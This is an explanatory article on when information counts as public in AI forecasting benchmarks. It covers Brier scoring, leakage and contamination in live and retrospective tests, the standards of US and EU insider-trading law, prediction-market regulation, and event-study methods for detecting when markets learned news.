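# When Information Counts as Public in Judging AI Forecasting Evaluations

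## What "public" has to mean in a forecasting test

A forecasting test asks a person or computer program how likely an event is, then compares the answer with what happens. Researchers increasingly give these tests to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Good forecasts are useful to governments and firms. The tests also seem hard to cheat because, unlike the answers to an old exam, the result of a future election cannot be in the text a model was trained on.

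The fairness of these tests now matters a good deal. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that superforecasters, people with an unusually strong record in forecasting tournaments, clearly outscored the best models of the time. By July 2026 several models had caught up, according to figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Other claims of parity rest on questions that were already settled when the model answered them. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* raises a more basic doubt about these claims, which is that information about the outcomes may have leaked to the model.

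Stock markets have long posed a similar problem. A trader who buys shares the day before good news may have judged well or may have had the news early, and courts and economists have each developed ways to tell when news became public. In AI forecasting, "public" can mean three things that do not always coincide: someone has released the information to the world at large, market prices already reflect it, or the model under test can access it.

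### Questions, scores and dates

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the matter. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, for instance, asked whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, with the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August as the source. The forecaster replies with a probability, and most researchers grade it with a score that goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern yes-or-no form it reads:

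Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to "yes" on question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% is off by 0.5 every time, whichever way things turn out, and 0.5 squared is 0.25, so 0.25 has become the usual mark of an uninformed forecaster. (Brier's own formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together. It therefore runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure.)

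Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q, which makes the second term zero. The first term comes from real uncertainty about the event, which careful reporting cannot reduce but seeing the answer can. A leaked answer lowers the expected score from 0.25 to zero on a question with a true chance of 50%, but only from 0.0475 to zero when the true chance is 5%.

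Small leaks can reorder a ranking. Wang and colleagues tested agents (models that can search and take several steps before answering) built on eight recent models. They report results on the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Converted back to Brier scores, the results are about 0.173 for the best agent and 0.181 for the fourth-best. If leaks had given the fourth-best agent the answers to about 13 of the 287 questions, and those questions were of average difficulty for it, it would have matched the best agent's score.

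Researchers run these tests in two ways. In a live benchmark, they collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and then wait. ForecastBench releases 1,000 questions every two weeks, and some won't resolve for ten years. In a retrospective test, which many researchers call a backtest, they use events that have already been settled and try to put the model in the position of someone who didn't yet know the outcome. Wang and colleagues posed all their questions as of 1 July 2026 and scored the answers immediately. Backtests appeal to researchers because they are fast, but they are difficult because someone has to reconstruct what was available on the chosen date and keep out everything that came later.

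Later information can reach a model through its training or its tools. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when they say the training data ends, and a retrospective test needs questions whose outcomes became known after that date. But these dates are not strict limits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a reference page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026 as both the training data cutoff and the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the point up to which Anthropic says the model is best informed and most dependable. The second description marks where good coverage ends and does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not to certify a test. They regard the release date as a firmer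 limit, provided the developer does not later add facts to the standing instructions that accompany the model.

The tools matter because many forecasting systems use retrieval, meaning they search the web or an archive while answering. A model with retrieval can read this morning's news regardless of its training cutoff.

### One question, six moments

In a hypothetical case, a medicines regulator is considering a heart drug made by a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A forecasting platform posts the question "Will the regulator approve the drug by 30 June?" The AI system under test gives a probability of 70%, and the regulator then approves the drug.

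| Moment | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Question opened | 1 April | The platform starts taking forecasts |
| Decision taken privately | 10 June | A committee votes behind closed doors to approve |
| Forecast date | 12 June | The system fixes its forecast at 70% |
| First disclosure | 17 June, 9 p.m. | An entry appears in the regulator's online register of approved drugs |
| Wide reporting | 18 June, 7 a.m. | The company issues a press release and news agencies carry it |
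| Resolution | 2 July | The platform settles the question as "yes" |

The system's score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Whether it deserves that score depends on the forecast date and on some of the other five dates.

The committee's vote does not make the question unfair. The matter was already decided on 12 June, so in a strict sense the system was predicting the past. But nobody outside the committee could look the decision up, so an outsider had the same work to do on 12 June as on 9 June. Wang and colleagues apply the same rule to their growth question, which was fair because the estimate had not appeared by 1 July, even though the quarter had ended. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also defines the field to cover any "future or currently unobserved target". The vote does add a risk, because from 10 June the decision could leak.

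Suppose the system instead makes its forecast at 10 p.m. on 17 June, when the register shows the approval but hardly anyone has noticed. A forecast of 70% is still as genuine as before if the system has no search tool. If it can search, someone has to check whether it opened the register, and a forecast of 99% at that hour would suggest that it had read the result rather than predicted it.

By noon on 18 June the outcome is almost certain. The platform will keep the question open for another two weeks, so any system that can read the news can answer 99% and score 0.0001. Including such answers would make a forecaster look far better than it is. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, when events settle a question early, a moderator can move its closing time back to a point when the outcome was still uncertain, and forecasters keep only the points they had earned by then.

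First disclosure of the answer can even come before the question opens. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so, but the question's writer didn't know. Metaculus sensibly resolved the question as ambiguous, but a platform can only do this when somebody notices the earlier disclosure.

These cases show that a live benchmark avoids leaking outcomes only if they are first disclosed after the forecast date. A future resolution date does not guarantee this, because resolution is an administrative step that may come days after the news. Claims that researchers often make for live benchmarks depend on this condition. Karger and colleagues describe ForecastBench as consisting of questions with "no known answer at the time of submission", and Wang and colleagues write that live benchmarks cannot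 leak outcomes.

### Disseminated, priced in, reachable

The heart drug also shows how much the three meanings of "public" can differ. Information is disseminated when someone has released it through channels that reach the market or the general public. This is roughly the sense that matters in law, where courts and regulators have had to decide how much release is enough. Information is priced in when a market price already reflects it. Information is reachable when the AI system being tested can obtain it at the time of the test, from its training or through its tools.

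At 7.30 a.m. on 18 June, the approval has been disseminated to every news agency. The share price does not yet reflect it, because the stock exchange opens at 8. A model with no search tool and training text that ends in April cannot know about it either. If that model now gives a 70% probability of approval, it is making a real forecast, even though anyone can read the outcome in the news. Every sound retrospective test depends on a model being able to forecast an event that is already public in this sense.

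Suppose instead that a committee member tells a friend about the vote on 11 June. The friend and a few others buy shares, and the price climbs so far that the official announcement barely moves it. The approval is priced in a week before the announcement. Economists look for such movements by calculating abnormal returns, the part of a share's return they would not have expected without the news. A forecasting system that searches only news articles finds nothing, because nobody has written about the approval yet. A system that can see share prices gets a hint, but prices rise for many reasons, so it can't be sure what the committee decided.

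In a third version, nobody leaks the news, and the regulator posts the approval on its register at 9 p.m. on 17 June without notifying the press. The exchange has closed and no investor is watching the page, but an AI agent searching for the drug's name opens it within seconds. The approval is now reachable. A lawyer could still conclude that the news was not yet out because the regulator had hardly disseminated it, and an economist could conclude the same because no price reflected it. The agent's forecast would be worthless as a forecast either way, because the agent had already read the outcome.

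The fairness of an AI test therefore depends on whether the model could reach the answer. The other two senses of "public" provide evidence about this. If a press release came out at a known hour, any system with web search could probably have found the answer from then on. A sudden price movement suggests that somebody had the answer, but it doesn't show that the model did.

### What contaminates each kind of test

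In general, a test is contaminated when access to the answer, or to information the test was designed to withhold, changes the score. Tests differ greatly in what they are designed to withhold.

A live forecaster is supposed to use as much public information as it can. If the regulator's outside advisers voted 12 to 1 for the heart drug at an open meeting in May, a system that finds the vote and raises its forecast to 90% has done its job well. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 54 questions that also had a price on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Without search tools, all eight did worse than the market price. With search, six came within three Brier Index points of it, some of them above. In a live forecasting test, contamination means that the system could obtain the outcome itself, by any route, before it fixed its forecast. A private message about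 the committee's vote would count if it appeared in the system's search results, even though nobody had made it public. The boundary is not always sharp, because a question about a yearly total is nearly answered once eleven monthly figures are out. A system that adds up those figures has done nothing wrong, but it is fair to complain that the question was too easy by the forecast date.

A forecaster may reasonably consult market prices, but as Paleka and colleagues observe, a model that matches the market by copying its price has shown very little. If the aim is to compare a model with the crowd's judgment, the crowd's forecast should be withheld from the model. Wang and colleagues accordingly blocked pages from known prediction-market sites.

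A retrospective test has a stricter rule, which excludes everything published after the forecast date, whether or not it reveals the outcome. Xu and colleagues formally define a forecast as admissible only if it depends solely on information available before the decision time. Suppose researchers test a new model on the heart-drug question and set the forecast date at 12 June. An article from 25 June about pharmacies preparing to stock the drug would spoil the test, even if it never mentioned the regulator. Contamination means access to any such later information that changes the score. This information need not come from a document. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking a model in 2025 a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". A model can therefore deduce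 the answer from the fact that its examiners already have it.

A forecasting test can also withhold too much. An analyst's note of 8 June predicting approval is legitimate evidence for a forecast dated 12 June, and should not be removed because it proved right. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system whose filter had access to the correct answers and hid an award-nomination forecast published two days before the announcement because it matched the result. Their own filter screens pages only by when their contents became public.

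Problem-solving benchmarks give the model mathematics or programming problems that it is supposed to solve by reasoning. Some are also called live because their makers keep adding newly written problems. Problem-solving benchmarks have no forecast date that separates permitted from forbidden information, because a published solution is not a legitimate input whatever its date. Contamination means that the solution, or enough of it to change the score, was reachable from the model's training or through its tools. A single post on an obscure forum is enough if the model has read it, but a solution that the problem's author has kept private does no harm, however old it is.

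## How finance law decides that information has become public

Lawyers sum up American insider trading law as "disclose or abstain". A company insider with important information that investors lack must either tell them or refrain from trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, applied this principle in *Cady, Roberts & Co* (1961). The board of the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright had voted to cut the company's quarterly dividend, and a director who also worked for a stockbroking firm told a colleague there. The colleague sold Curtiss-Wright shares before the public heard the news, and the SEC ruled that the sale broke the law against fraud in share dealing.

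The duty ends when the information becomes public. The leading case on when that happens is *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court explained that the law aims to give investors equal access to material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. Insiders don't have to share their expert analysis or educated guesses, and outsiders who know the basic facts must draw their own conclusions.

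### The morning of 16 April 1964

In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found copper, zinc and silver along some 600 feet of core. Managers kept the result secret while the company bought the surrounding land, and several people who knew about the find bought shares in the meantime. On 11 April 1964 two New York newspapers reported rumours of a rich strike. The next day the company issued a press release that called the reports exaggerated and promised a definite statement later, which it gave on 16 April.

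| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About midnight | David Crawford, the company secretary, orders 300 shares |
| 8.30 | Crawford orders another 300 |
| 9.40 | Ontario's Minister of Mines gives a short statement to the Canadian media |
| 10.00 to 10.10 or 10.15 | The company reads a full statement to American financial reporters |
| Shortly before 10.20 | Francis Coates, a director, leaves the press conference and orders 2,000 shares from his son-in-law, a broker |
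| 10.29 | The news appears on the private wire of the stockbroker Merrill Lynch |
| From 10.31 | The son-in-law and his customers buy 1,500 shares |
| 10.54 | The news appears on the Dow Jones "broad tape", the most widely read financial news service of the time |

*The Northern Miner*, a Canadian trade paper, also confirmed the strike in its issue of 16 April, and parts of its report reached a few New York investment firms that morning.

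Crawford and Coates conceded that they had known something material but argued that the news was already out. The trial judge had accepted this argument from Coates because the company had made its announcement before he telephoned. The Second Circuit rejected the argument for both men. It held that insiders must wait until the company has disclosed the information "in a manner sufficient to insure its availability to the investing public". The rumours did not meet this standard, especially after the company had denied them. A trade paper and a brief statement in Canada could not replace the full announcement that the company had promised. Reading that announcement to reporters was only the first step in disseminating it, and at the very least Coates should have waited until he could reasonably expect the news to be on the Dow Jones tape.

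The test is when Coates could expect the news to appear on the tape, which happened to be slow that day. The tape usually carried a story two or three minutes after a reporter finished dictating it, so the judges worked out that this one could not have appeared before 10.22. Coates had called by 10.20. A director who called at 10.30 would have been a harder case, since he could have expected the news to be out although it did not appear for another 24 minutes. The judges also judged the timing by when an insider places an order, because otherwise insiders could place orders early and have them carried out seconds after an announcement.

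In footnote 18 the judges considered insider trading after the news is on the tape. Some news is "not readily translatable into investment action", and an insider who has had time to study it keeps an advantage for a while after everyone can read it. The judges said that insiders may not exploit this advantage by trading immediately. They did not say how long insiders should wait, because the only insider who had bought after 10.54 was not part of the appeal. They hoped that the SEC would write rules to make this more predictable.

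The law therefore treats news as public once ordinary investors have had a fair chance to learn it, which can be well after a diligent reader could have found it. Coates telephoned about forty minutes after the minister announced the strike. Buying was already heavy, and 117,400 shares were traded in the first 55 minutes, compared with 43,800 on the whole of the previous day. If a forecasting platform had asked a question about the strike, first disclosure would have come no later than 9.40.

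### Recognised channels and time to react

In 1973 the SEC turned these ideas into a general test, in a case about news that had circulated privately before the cosmetics company Faberge issued a press release. *Inside Information* (Lipton, 1973), a New York lawyer's memo to his firm's clients, quoted the SEC's reasoning at length as a warning against private briefings. Under the test, a company must release its news through "recognized channels of distribution", in a way calculated to reach the securities market as a whole. Investors must then have a reasonable time to react, and how long they need depends on how the company released the news and how complex the news is.

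The SEC was strict about which channels could make information public. It did not accept a message on AutEx, a wire service, because it reached only a limited number of institutional subscribers. It also rejected an officer's telephone calls and briefings for favoured analysts under any circumstances. The Commission feared that if private disclosures counted as public, investors would compete for tips and ordinary people would lose money.

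It set no fixed waiting period. In the earlier heart drug example, investors would need little time to understand an approval. They might need days if the company instead published a long trial report that showed, deep in an appendix, that the drug failed in older patients. Under either test, an insider cannot rely only on the document being available.

Rumours complicate the matter because they make part of the information public. On 8 November 1990 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the telephone company AT&T and the computer maker NCR were discussing ways to combine their businesses, possibly through an acquisition, but its sources warned that the talks might fail. The same day an AT&T vice president told a friend that he believed the article and that AT&T was going to try to acquire NCR. The friend bought NCR securities. In *United States v. Mylett* (1996), the Second Circuit majority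 held that the tip was nonpublic because it was more specific and more certain than anything in the press. One judge dissented on the earliest trades, arguing that AT&T had not yet decided to bid, so there was no such fact to pass on. On the majority's view, information that justifies a higher probability can remain nonpublic even when the press has widely covered the subject.

### When the price already contains the secret

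The same court, the Second Circuit, used a quite different test in *United States v. Libera* (1993). Shares recommended in *Business Week*'s "Inside Wall Street" column tended to rise, and the publisher kept each issue confidential until 5 p.m. on Thursday. Workers at a Connecticut printing plant smuggled copies out on Thursday mornings, at one stage for $30 each, and Benjamin Libera and Francis Sablone bought the recommended shares before other readers could. Libera made about $95,000 and Sablone about $36,000.

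Libera and Sablone argued that the column was already public, because the shares had usually begun to climb on Wednesday and so others evidently had the column too. The judges agreed that information can be public even if nobody has announced it and only a few people know it, as long as those people's trading has caused it "to be fully impounded into the price". After that, nobody can make a further profit from the information, so nobody can misuse it by trading. But the two men had conceded that the shares kept rising after the magazine went on general sale. The price had therefore not fully absorbed the column on Thursday morning, and the court upheld their convictions.

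In the heart drug example, this price test and the dissemination test in *Faberge* can give different results. Suppose the company's shares will be worth $14 if the regulator approves the drug and $6 if it refuses. The shares trade at $10 when the committee votes on 10 June, and a member leaks the vote. By 16 June, secret buying has pushed the price to $14, two days before the press release. Under *Faberge*, the approval remains nonpublic until the company has released the news and investors have had time to react. It is already public on 16 June under *Libera*, because a buyer who knows about the vote can no longer profit from it. If the buying had stopped at $12, half the profit would remain and the approval would be nonpublic under both tests.

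The price test is hard to apply at the time, because shares rise for many reasons, but judges can see how the price moved afterwards. In *Mylett*, the defendant suggested that the market might already have absorbed the news of the bid. The Second Circuit answered that NCR's shares had jumped by $24.75 to $81.50 after the formal announcement.

Trading by people with secret information does not always move the price in the right direction, let alone by the full amount. The SEC's *In the Matters of Investors Management Co., Inc. et al* (1971) concerned investment firms that learned privately, between 21 and 23 June 1966, that the earnings of Douglas Aircraft had collapsed. They sold 154,500 shares, some of them borrowed, for more than $13 million. The price still rose from a high of 90 on the first day to 90½ on the second, apparently because a newspaper had published an optimistic article about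 the aerospace industry. It fell to 76 on 24 June, when Douglas announced the figures, and to 69 on the next trading day.

The opinion in *Libera* also leaves open whether announced news stays nonpublic until the price has caught up and nobody can profit from it. The judges described full pricing as a way for information to become public without an announcement, so they had no need to decide what follows an announcement. Texas Gulf shares closed at $36⅜ on the day of the announcement, and the Southern District of New York's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Company* (1966) records that they reached $58⅜ on 30 April. Even if the strike caused the whole rise, it would be odd to call the strike secret for two weeks after the company had announced it to the financial press.

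### From the ticker tape to Facebook

By the late 1990s many companies were giving analysts important news in private calls, and it was unclear whether insider trading law prohibited this. In 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure". It requires a company that intentionally gives material nonpublic information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, to release it to everyone at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must release the information to everyone promptly, and at most 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure or by the time the next day's trading opens in New York, whichever is later.

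A company can comply with Regulation FD by filing a form with the SEC, or by any method "reasonably designed to provide broad, non-exclusionary distribution of the information to the public". Compliance depends on the method the company chooses. *Faberge* also requires that investors have had time to react, so a company can satisfy Regulation FD the moment it files while its directors still have to wait before they trade.

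In 2000 the SEC did not think that posting news on a company's own website was enough by itself. It relaxed this view in 2008 guidance that adapted the *Faberge* test to the web. A posting could make information public if the site was a recognised channel of distribution, the posting made the information available to the market in general, and investors had had a reasonable time to react. The SEC told companies to consider whether investors knew to look at the site, whether the company regularly posted news there and whether the press usually picked it up. A page that anyone can open may therefore fail the test if nobody has a reason to look at it. The section "Open sources that few people read" covers how the law treats sources that are technically open but hard to find.

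A Facebook post soon tested the guidance. On 3 July 2012 Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in June. The page had over 200,000 subscribers, but Netflix had never told investors to expect company news there, and it issued no press release or SEC filing with the figure. The shares, already rising that morning, went from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day. The SEC took no enforcement action. In a 2013 report on the case, it said that companies could use social media to disclose information if they told investors in advance which accounts to follow. It added that without such notice, an executive's personal page was unlikely to qualify as public disclosure, even with a large audience.

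Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, inside information must also be information that has not "been made public". It must be precise and likely to have a significant effect on prices if it were made public. The regulation does not define "made public". The nearest guide is Article 17, which requires companies to publish inside information in a way that allows "fast access and complete, correct and timely assessment" by the public. More detailed rules require them to reach as wide a public as possible, free of charge and at the same time across the Union. The word "assessment" reflects a concern similar to the one in footnote 18, that people need to understand news as well as receive it. But Article 17 governs how companies publish, and does not settle whether a newspaper or a stranger online can make the same information public first.

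### Lawful to trade on, but still secret

In the United States, a trade can be legal even if the information behind it is not public, because liability usually also requires a breach of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) describes the two main routes to liability under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud. Under the "classical" theory, directors and other insiders breach a duty to the shareholders they trade with. Under the "misappropriation" theory, an outsider breaches a duty to whoever entrusted them with the information, as when a lawyer advising a takeover bidder secretly buys shares in the target. The printing workers in *Libera* fell under the misappropriation theory because they had breached a duty to their employer and the publisher.

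The Supreme Court has rejected a broader rule that nobody may trade on material nonpublic information. Suppose a stranger in a café overhears two members of the drug committee discussing their vote and buys shares. The stranger owes them no duty and probably does not violate Rule 10b-5, even though the vote is still not public. Europe's Market Abuse Regulation is stricter and forbids trading by anyone who has inside information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information.

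Other American fraud laws also have gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Blaszczak* that advance knowledge of a federal agency's decision is not government "property" under two criminal fraud statutes. Officials who trade on such knowledge, and people they tip off, do not violate those statutes. It is unclear whether the same limit applies to Rule 10b-5. Advance knowledge of a federal regulator's vote on a heart drug would be knowledge of this kind. So even if nobody prosecuted traders who made money before an announcement, the news may not have been public when they traded.

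### Prediction markets

Researchers compare AI forecasts with prices on prediction markets. A typical contract on these markets pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US markets in futures and other derivatives, claims authority over these contracts on the exchanges it registers, but part of that claim is in dispute. By April 2026, two federal district courts had agreed that sports contracts fall within the legal category the CFTC relies on, and two had disagreed.

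The CFTC's main tool against insider trading is Rule 180.1, which it adopted in 2011 after Congress widened its powers. The rule copies much of Rule 10b-5 and prohibits fraud and deception in derivatives trading. The Congressional Research Service notes that the classical theory rarely applies to derivatives, because the people who trade them do not usually owe each other any special duty. The CFTC has used the misappropriation theory against employees of trading firms who traded for themselves on their employers' confidential information.

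The CFTC has also said that Rule 180.1 does not stop people from trading on nonpublic information that they obtained lawfully, as participants in derivatives markets have long done. It is ordinary business, for example, for a grain merchant to buy wheat futures before placing a huge order for wheat that other traders don't know about. A prediction-market price can therefore lawfully reflect information that nobody has disseminated. A model that forecasts less accurately than such a price may have reasoned as well as the traders did from the information available to it.

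On 25 February 2026 the CFTC issued an advisory on insider trading in prediction markets. It discussed two people whom Kalshi, a registered exchange, had already fined and suspended. One was a political candidate who traded contracts on his own candidacy. The other worked for a company affiliated with a YouTube channel and traded contracts on the channel's videos. The CFTC said that both had "potentially" violated Rule 180.1. Misappropriation is a natural theory for the employee, who was using information from his job. It fits the candidate less well, because it is hard to see whose confidence he betrayed. The agency suggested that his trades might have been part of a manipulative scheme or a practice that operated as a fraud, but it did not explain how, and at least one commentator has doubted that the theory would work under existing law.

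Kalshi's rules cover more than misappropriation. The exchange forbids anyone with access to relevant material nonpublic information from trading before it is "made publicly available", whether or not they breach a duty. It also bars anyone who has any influence over the outcome, which includes the candidate. Some members of Congress want federal law to go further too. One Senate bill would ban the use of material nonpublic information on prediction markets. Another proposal, the BETS OFF Act, would stop registered exchanges from listing certain non-economic contracts if any person knows the outcome in advance. That last standard is far stricter than dissemination or pricing. Applied to forecasting questions, it would have ruled out the heart-drug question as soon as the committee voted. Congress was still considering both bills in April 2026. Interest had grown after several large, well-timed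 bets, discussed in "Outcomes that leak to a few people before they are announced".

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules on which contracts exchanges may list. In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), it said it would weigh threats to market integrity when deciding whether certain contracts, such as those on war or gaming, are against the public interest. It would also weigh how useful the contracts are for gathering information, and it praised market prices as forecasts that can take in new information quickly. These two considerations can conflict, since a trader with inside knowledge may make a price more accurate while cheating the person on the other side of the trade. The CFTC also warned about contracts on whether someone will say a particular word or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. It sees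 a heightened risk of manipulation in these contracts and expects platforms to address that risk before listing them.

The agency has since moved to improve its records of who is trading. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. This should make it easier for investigators to connect a well-timed bet to a person who had early access to the outcome.

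## How event studies measure when a market learned something

In *Mylett*, NCR's shares jumped so sharply that the judges could see without statistics that the takeover bid had surprised investors. Most news has a smaller effect, and share prices also move on days with no news. To tell whether news moved a price, economists use a method called the event study. They estimate how the price would have moved without the news, subtract this from the actual movement, and test whether chance could explain the difference.

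MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces event studies to James Dolley, who in 1933 examined 95 stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones. The price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26, but Dolley did not adjust for movements in the wider market. Two papers from the late 1960s introduced essentially the method that economists use today. Ball and Brown (1968) studied company earnings, and Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll (1969) studied stock splits. Companies often raise their dividends when they split their shares, so Fama and his co-authors removed the effect of those increases to isolate that of the split. In MacKinlay's view, the US Supreme Court had implicitly accepted the method by 1988 as a way to decide whether information is material in insider trading cases.

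### From a share price to an abnormal return

A researcher first identifies the event date, when the news came out, and chooses an event window of one or more days around it. The researcher then uses an estimation window, an earlier period of perhaps 120 or 250 trading days, to estimate how the share normally behaves. The two windows should not overlap, or the reaction to the news would distort that estimate.

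Using the estimation window, the researcher fits an equation called the market model:

R = a + bRₘ + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day (the percentage change in its value), and Rₘ is the return on the whole market, usually measured by a broad index such as the S&P 500. b describes how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and a is its average return on days when the market is flat. The residual, e, is the part of the return that the market does not explain. The researcher picks the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The standard deviation of the residuals, σ, measures how much the share's return typically varies for reasons other than market movements.

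The abnormal return (AR) on a day in the event window is the actual return minus the return that the model predicts:

AR = R − (a + bRₘ)

Adding up the abnormal returns over a window of L days gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. If the news had no effect, the CAR should differ from zero only by chance, with a standard error of

SE = σ√L

The standard error grows with the square root of L because random gains and losses on different days partly cancel out. Uncertainty about a and b also adds a little, but this hardly matters when the estimation window is long. Finally, the researcher divides the CAR by its standard error. Chance alone produces a ratio above about 2 or below about -2 roughly one time in twenty, and economists usually treat a ratio that large in either direction as statistically significant.

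In one version of the heart drug case, investors already thought approval likely. For the company's shares, σ is 2%, *b* is 1.5, and *a* is too small to matter. On 18 June, when the company issues its press release, the market rises 1% and the shares rise 6.5%. The model predicts a rise of 1.5%, so the abnormal return is 5%, or 2.5 standard errors. Any one-day abnormal return above about 4% would stand out, so this one does.

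Suppose the shares had also gained an abnormal 8% over the ten trading days before the announcement. The standard error for ten days is 2% × √10, or 6.3%, so a drift would have to reach about 12.6% to be clearly distinguishable from ordinary variation. The 8% gain is larger than the jump on the announcement and may well reflect a leak, but shares like these drift by at least that much, up or down, in about one ten-day period in five.

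The researcher must also choose the date before looking at the prices. In a year of 250 trading days, these shares would make about eleven abnormal moves of more than 4% by chance. Someone who searched ten ordinary days for a sign of a leak would have a 37% chance of finding at least one such move. Event studies are therefore much better at testing whether a market learned something on a known date than at finding an unknown date.

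### Averages over many firms

Economists usually study many events together. Averaging over N unrelated events divides the standard error by √N. With 100 companies like the drug maker, the one-day standard error falls from 2% to 0.2%, and an average jump of 0.4% would be large enough to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

MacKinlay demonstrates this with 600 quarterly earnings announcements made between 1989 and 1993 by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial index. He classifies an announcement as good news if earnings beat the analysts' average forecast by more than 2.5%, and as bad news if they fell short by more than 2.5%.

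| Type of news | Announcements | Average abnormal return on the day | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 189 | +0.965% | 0.104% | 9.28 |
| Neither | 173 | −0.091% | 0.098% | −0.93 |
| Bad | 238 | −0.679% | 0.098% | −6.93 |

Good and bad news both moved prices far more than chance would explain. The market model made the test more precise. When MacKinlay instead compared each share's return with its own past average, the standard error for good news rose from 0.104% to 0.130%. Prices also moved in the expected direction on the day after the announcement, probably because some companies had reported after the stock market closed. They had drifted that way before the announcement too, a pattern discussed in "Outcomes that leak to a few people before they are announced".

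These averages are a poor guide to any single announcement. A standard error of 0.104% across 189 announcements implies a standard deviation of about 1.4% for each one. The average reaction to good news was smaller than that, so nobody could have reliably recognised a typical good-news day from one company's share price. Very different patterns can also produce the same average. If 100 companies gain 1% on average, all of them may have gained 1%, or ten may have gained 10% while the rest did not move.

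MacKinlay also calculates the power of the test, meaning the chance that it detects a real effect. If σ and the true effect are both 2%, the power is 99% with 20 events but only 17% with one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, therefore regard studies of single firms as case studies and recommend that academic researchers estimate averages instead. But someone who suspects that the answer to one forecasting question leaked has only one event to study. Unless the leak moved the price a great deal, an event study will probably miss it.

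Shorter intervals make an effect easier to detect because less unrelated price movement builds up in them. In MacKinlay's example of a 1% effect across 50 companies, a researcher has a 94% chance of detecting the effect with daily prices, 35% with weekly prices and 12% with monthly prices.

### From minutes to milliseconds

Trade-by-trade price records let researchers measure how quickly a market reacts. Patell and Wolfson (1984) studied earnings and dividend announcements on the Dow Jones broad tape, the news service in the Texas Gulf case. Prices began to react within a few minutes at most. Simple trading rules stopped making money after five to ten minutes, although some further gains appeared overnight and at the next morning's opening. Prices remained unusually volatile for several hours.

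By 2000 the reaction was faster. Busse and Green (2002), in *Market efficiency in real time*, studied two segments on the American business channel CNBC that reported analysts' opinions of individual shares while the stock market was open. They videotaped the broadcasts from June to October 2000, and the final sample was 322 reports, according to Alpha Architect's *Market Efficiency in Real-Time* (2011). Prices began to move within seconds of a company's first mention and fully reflected positive reports within a minute. Traders could make a small profit from positive reports in the midday segment, but only if they bought within 15 seconds.

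*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) studies an unusually clear case of a small group trading on information before everyone else. The University of Michigan surveys American households and publishes an index of their confidence in the economy. From 2007, the news company Thomson Reuters sold the index two seconds early, at 9:54:58, to about a dozen high-speed trading clients, who each paid more than $6,000 a month. Its other subscribers received the figure at 9:55:00, and the university put it on its website at 10:00:00.

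Hu and colleagues examined 54 releases between January 2009 and June 2013, using S&P 500 futures prices. In the first second of early access, trading averaged 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 per second at quiet times. When the released index was worse than economists had forecast, the futures fell by an average of 0.104% in that second. For both good and bad news, between 85% and 89% of the one-second move came in the first 200 milliseconds. A 0.1% change would be hard to notice in an ordinary day's trading, but it is about seven times the standard deviation of the price over one quiet second.

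The price had finished adjusting by 9:55:00, and Hu and colleagues found no further drift. The market had therefore priced in the index almost two seconds before Thomson Reuters disseminated it.

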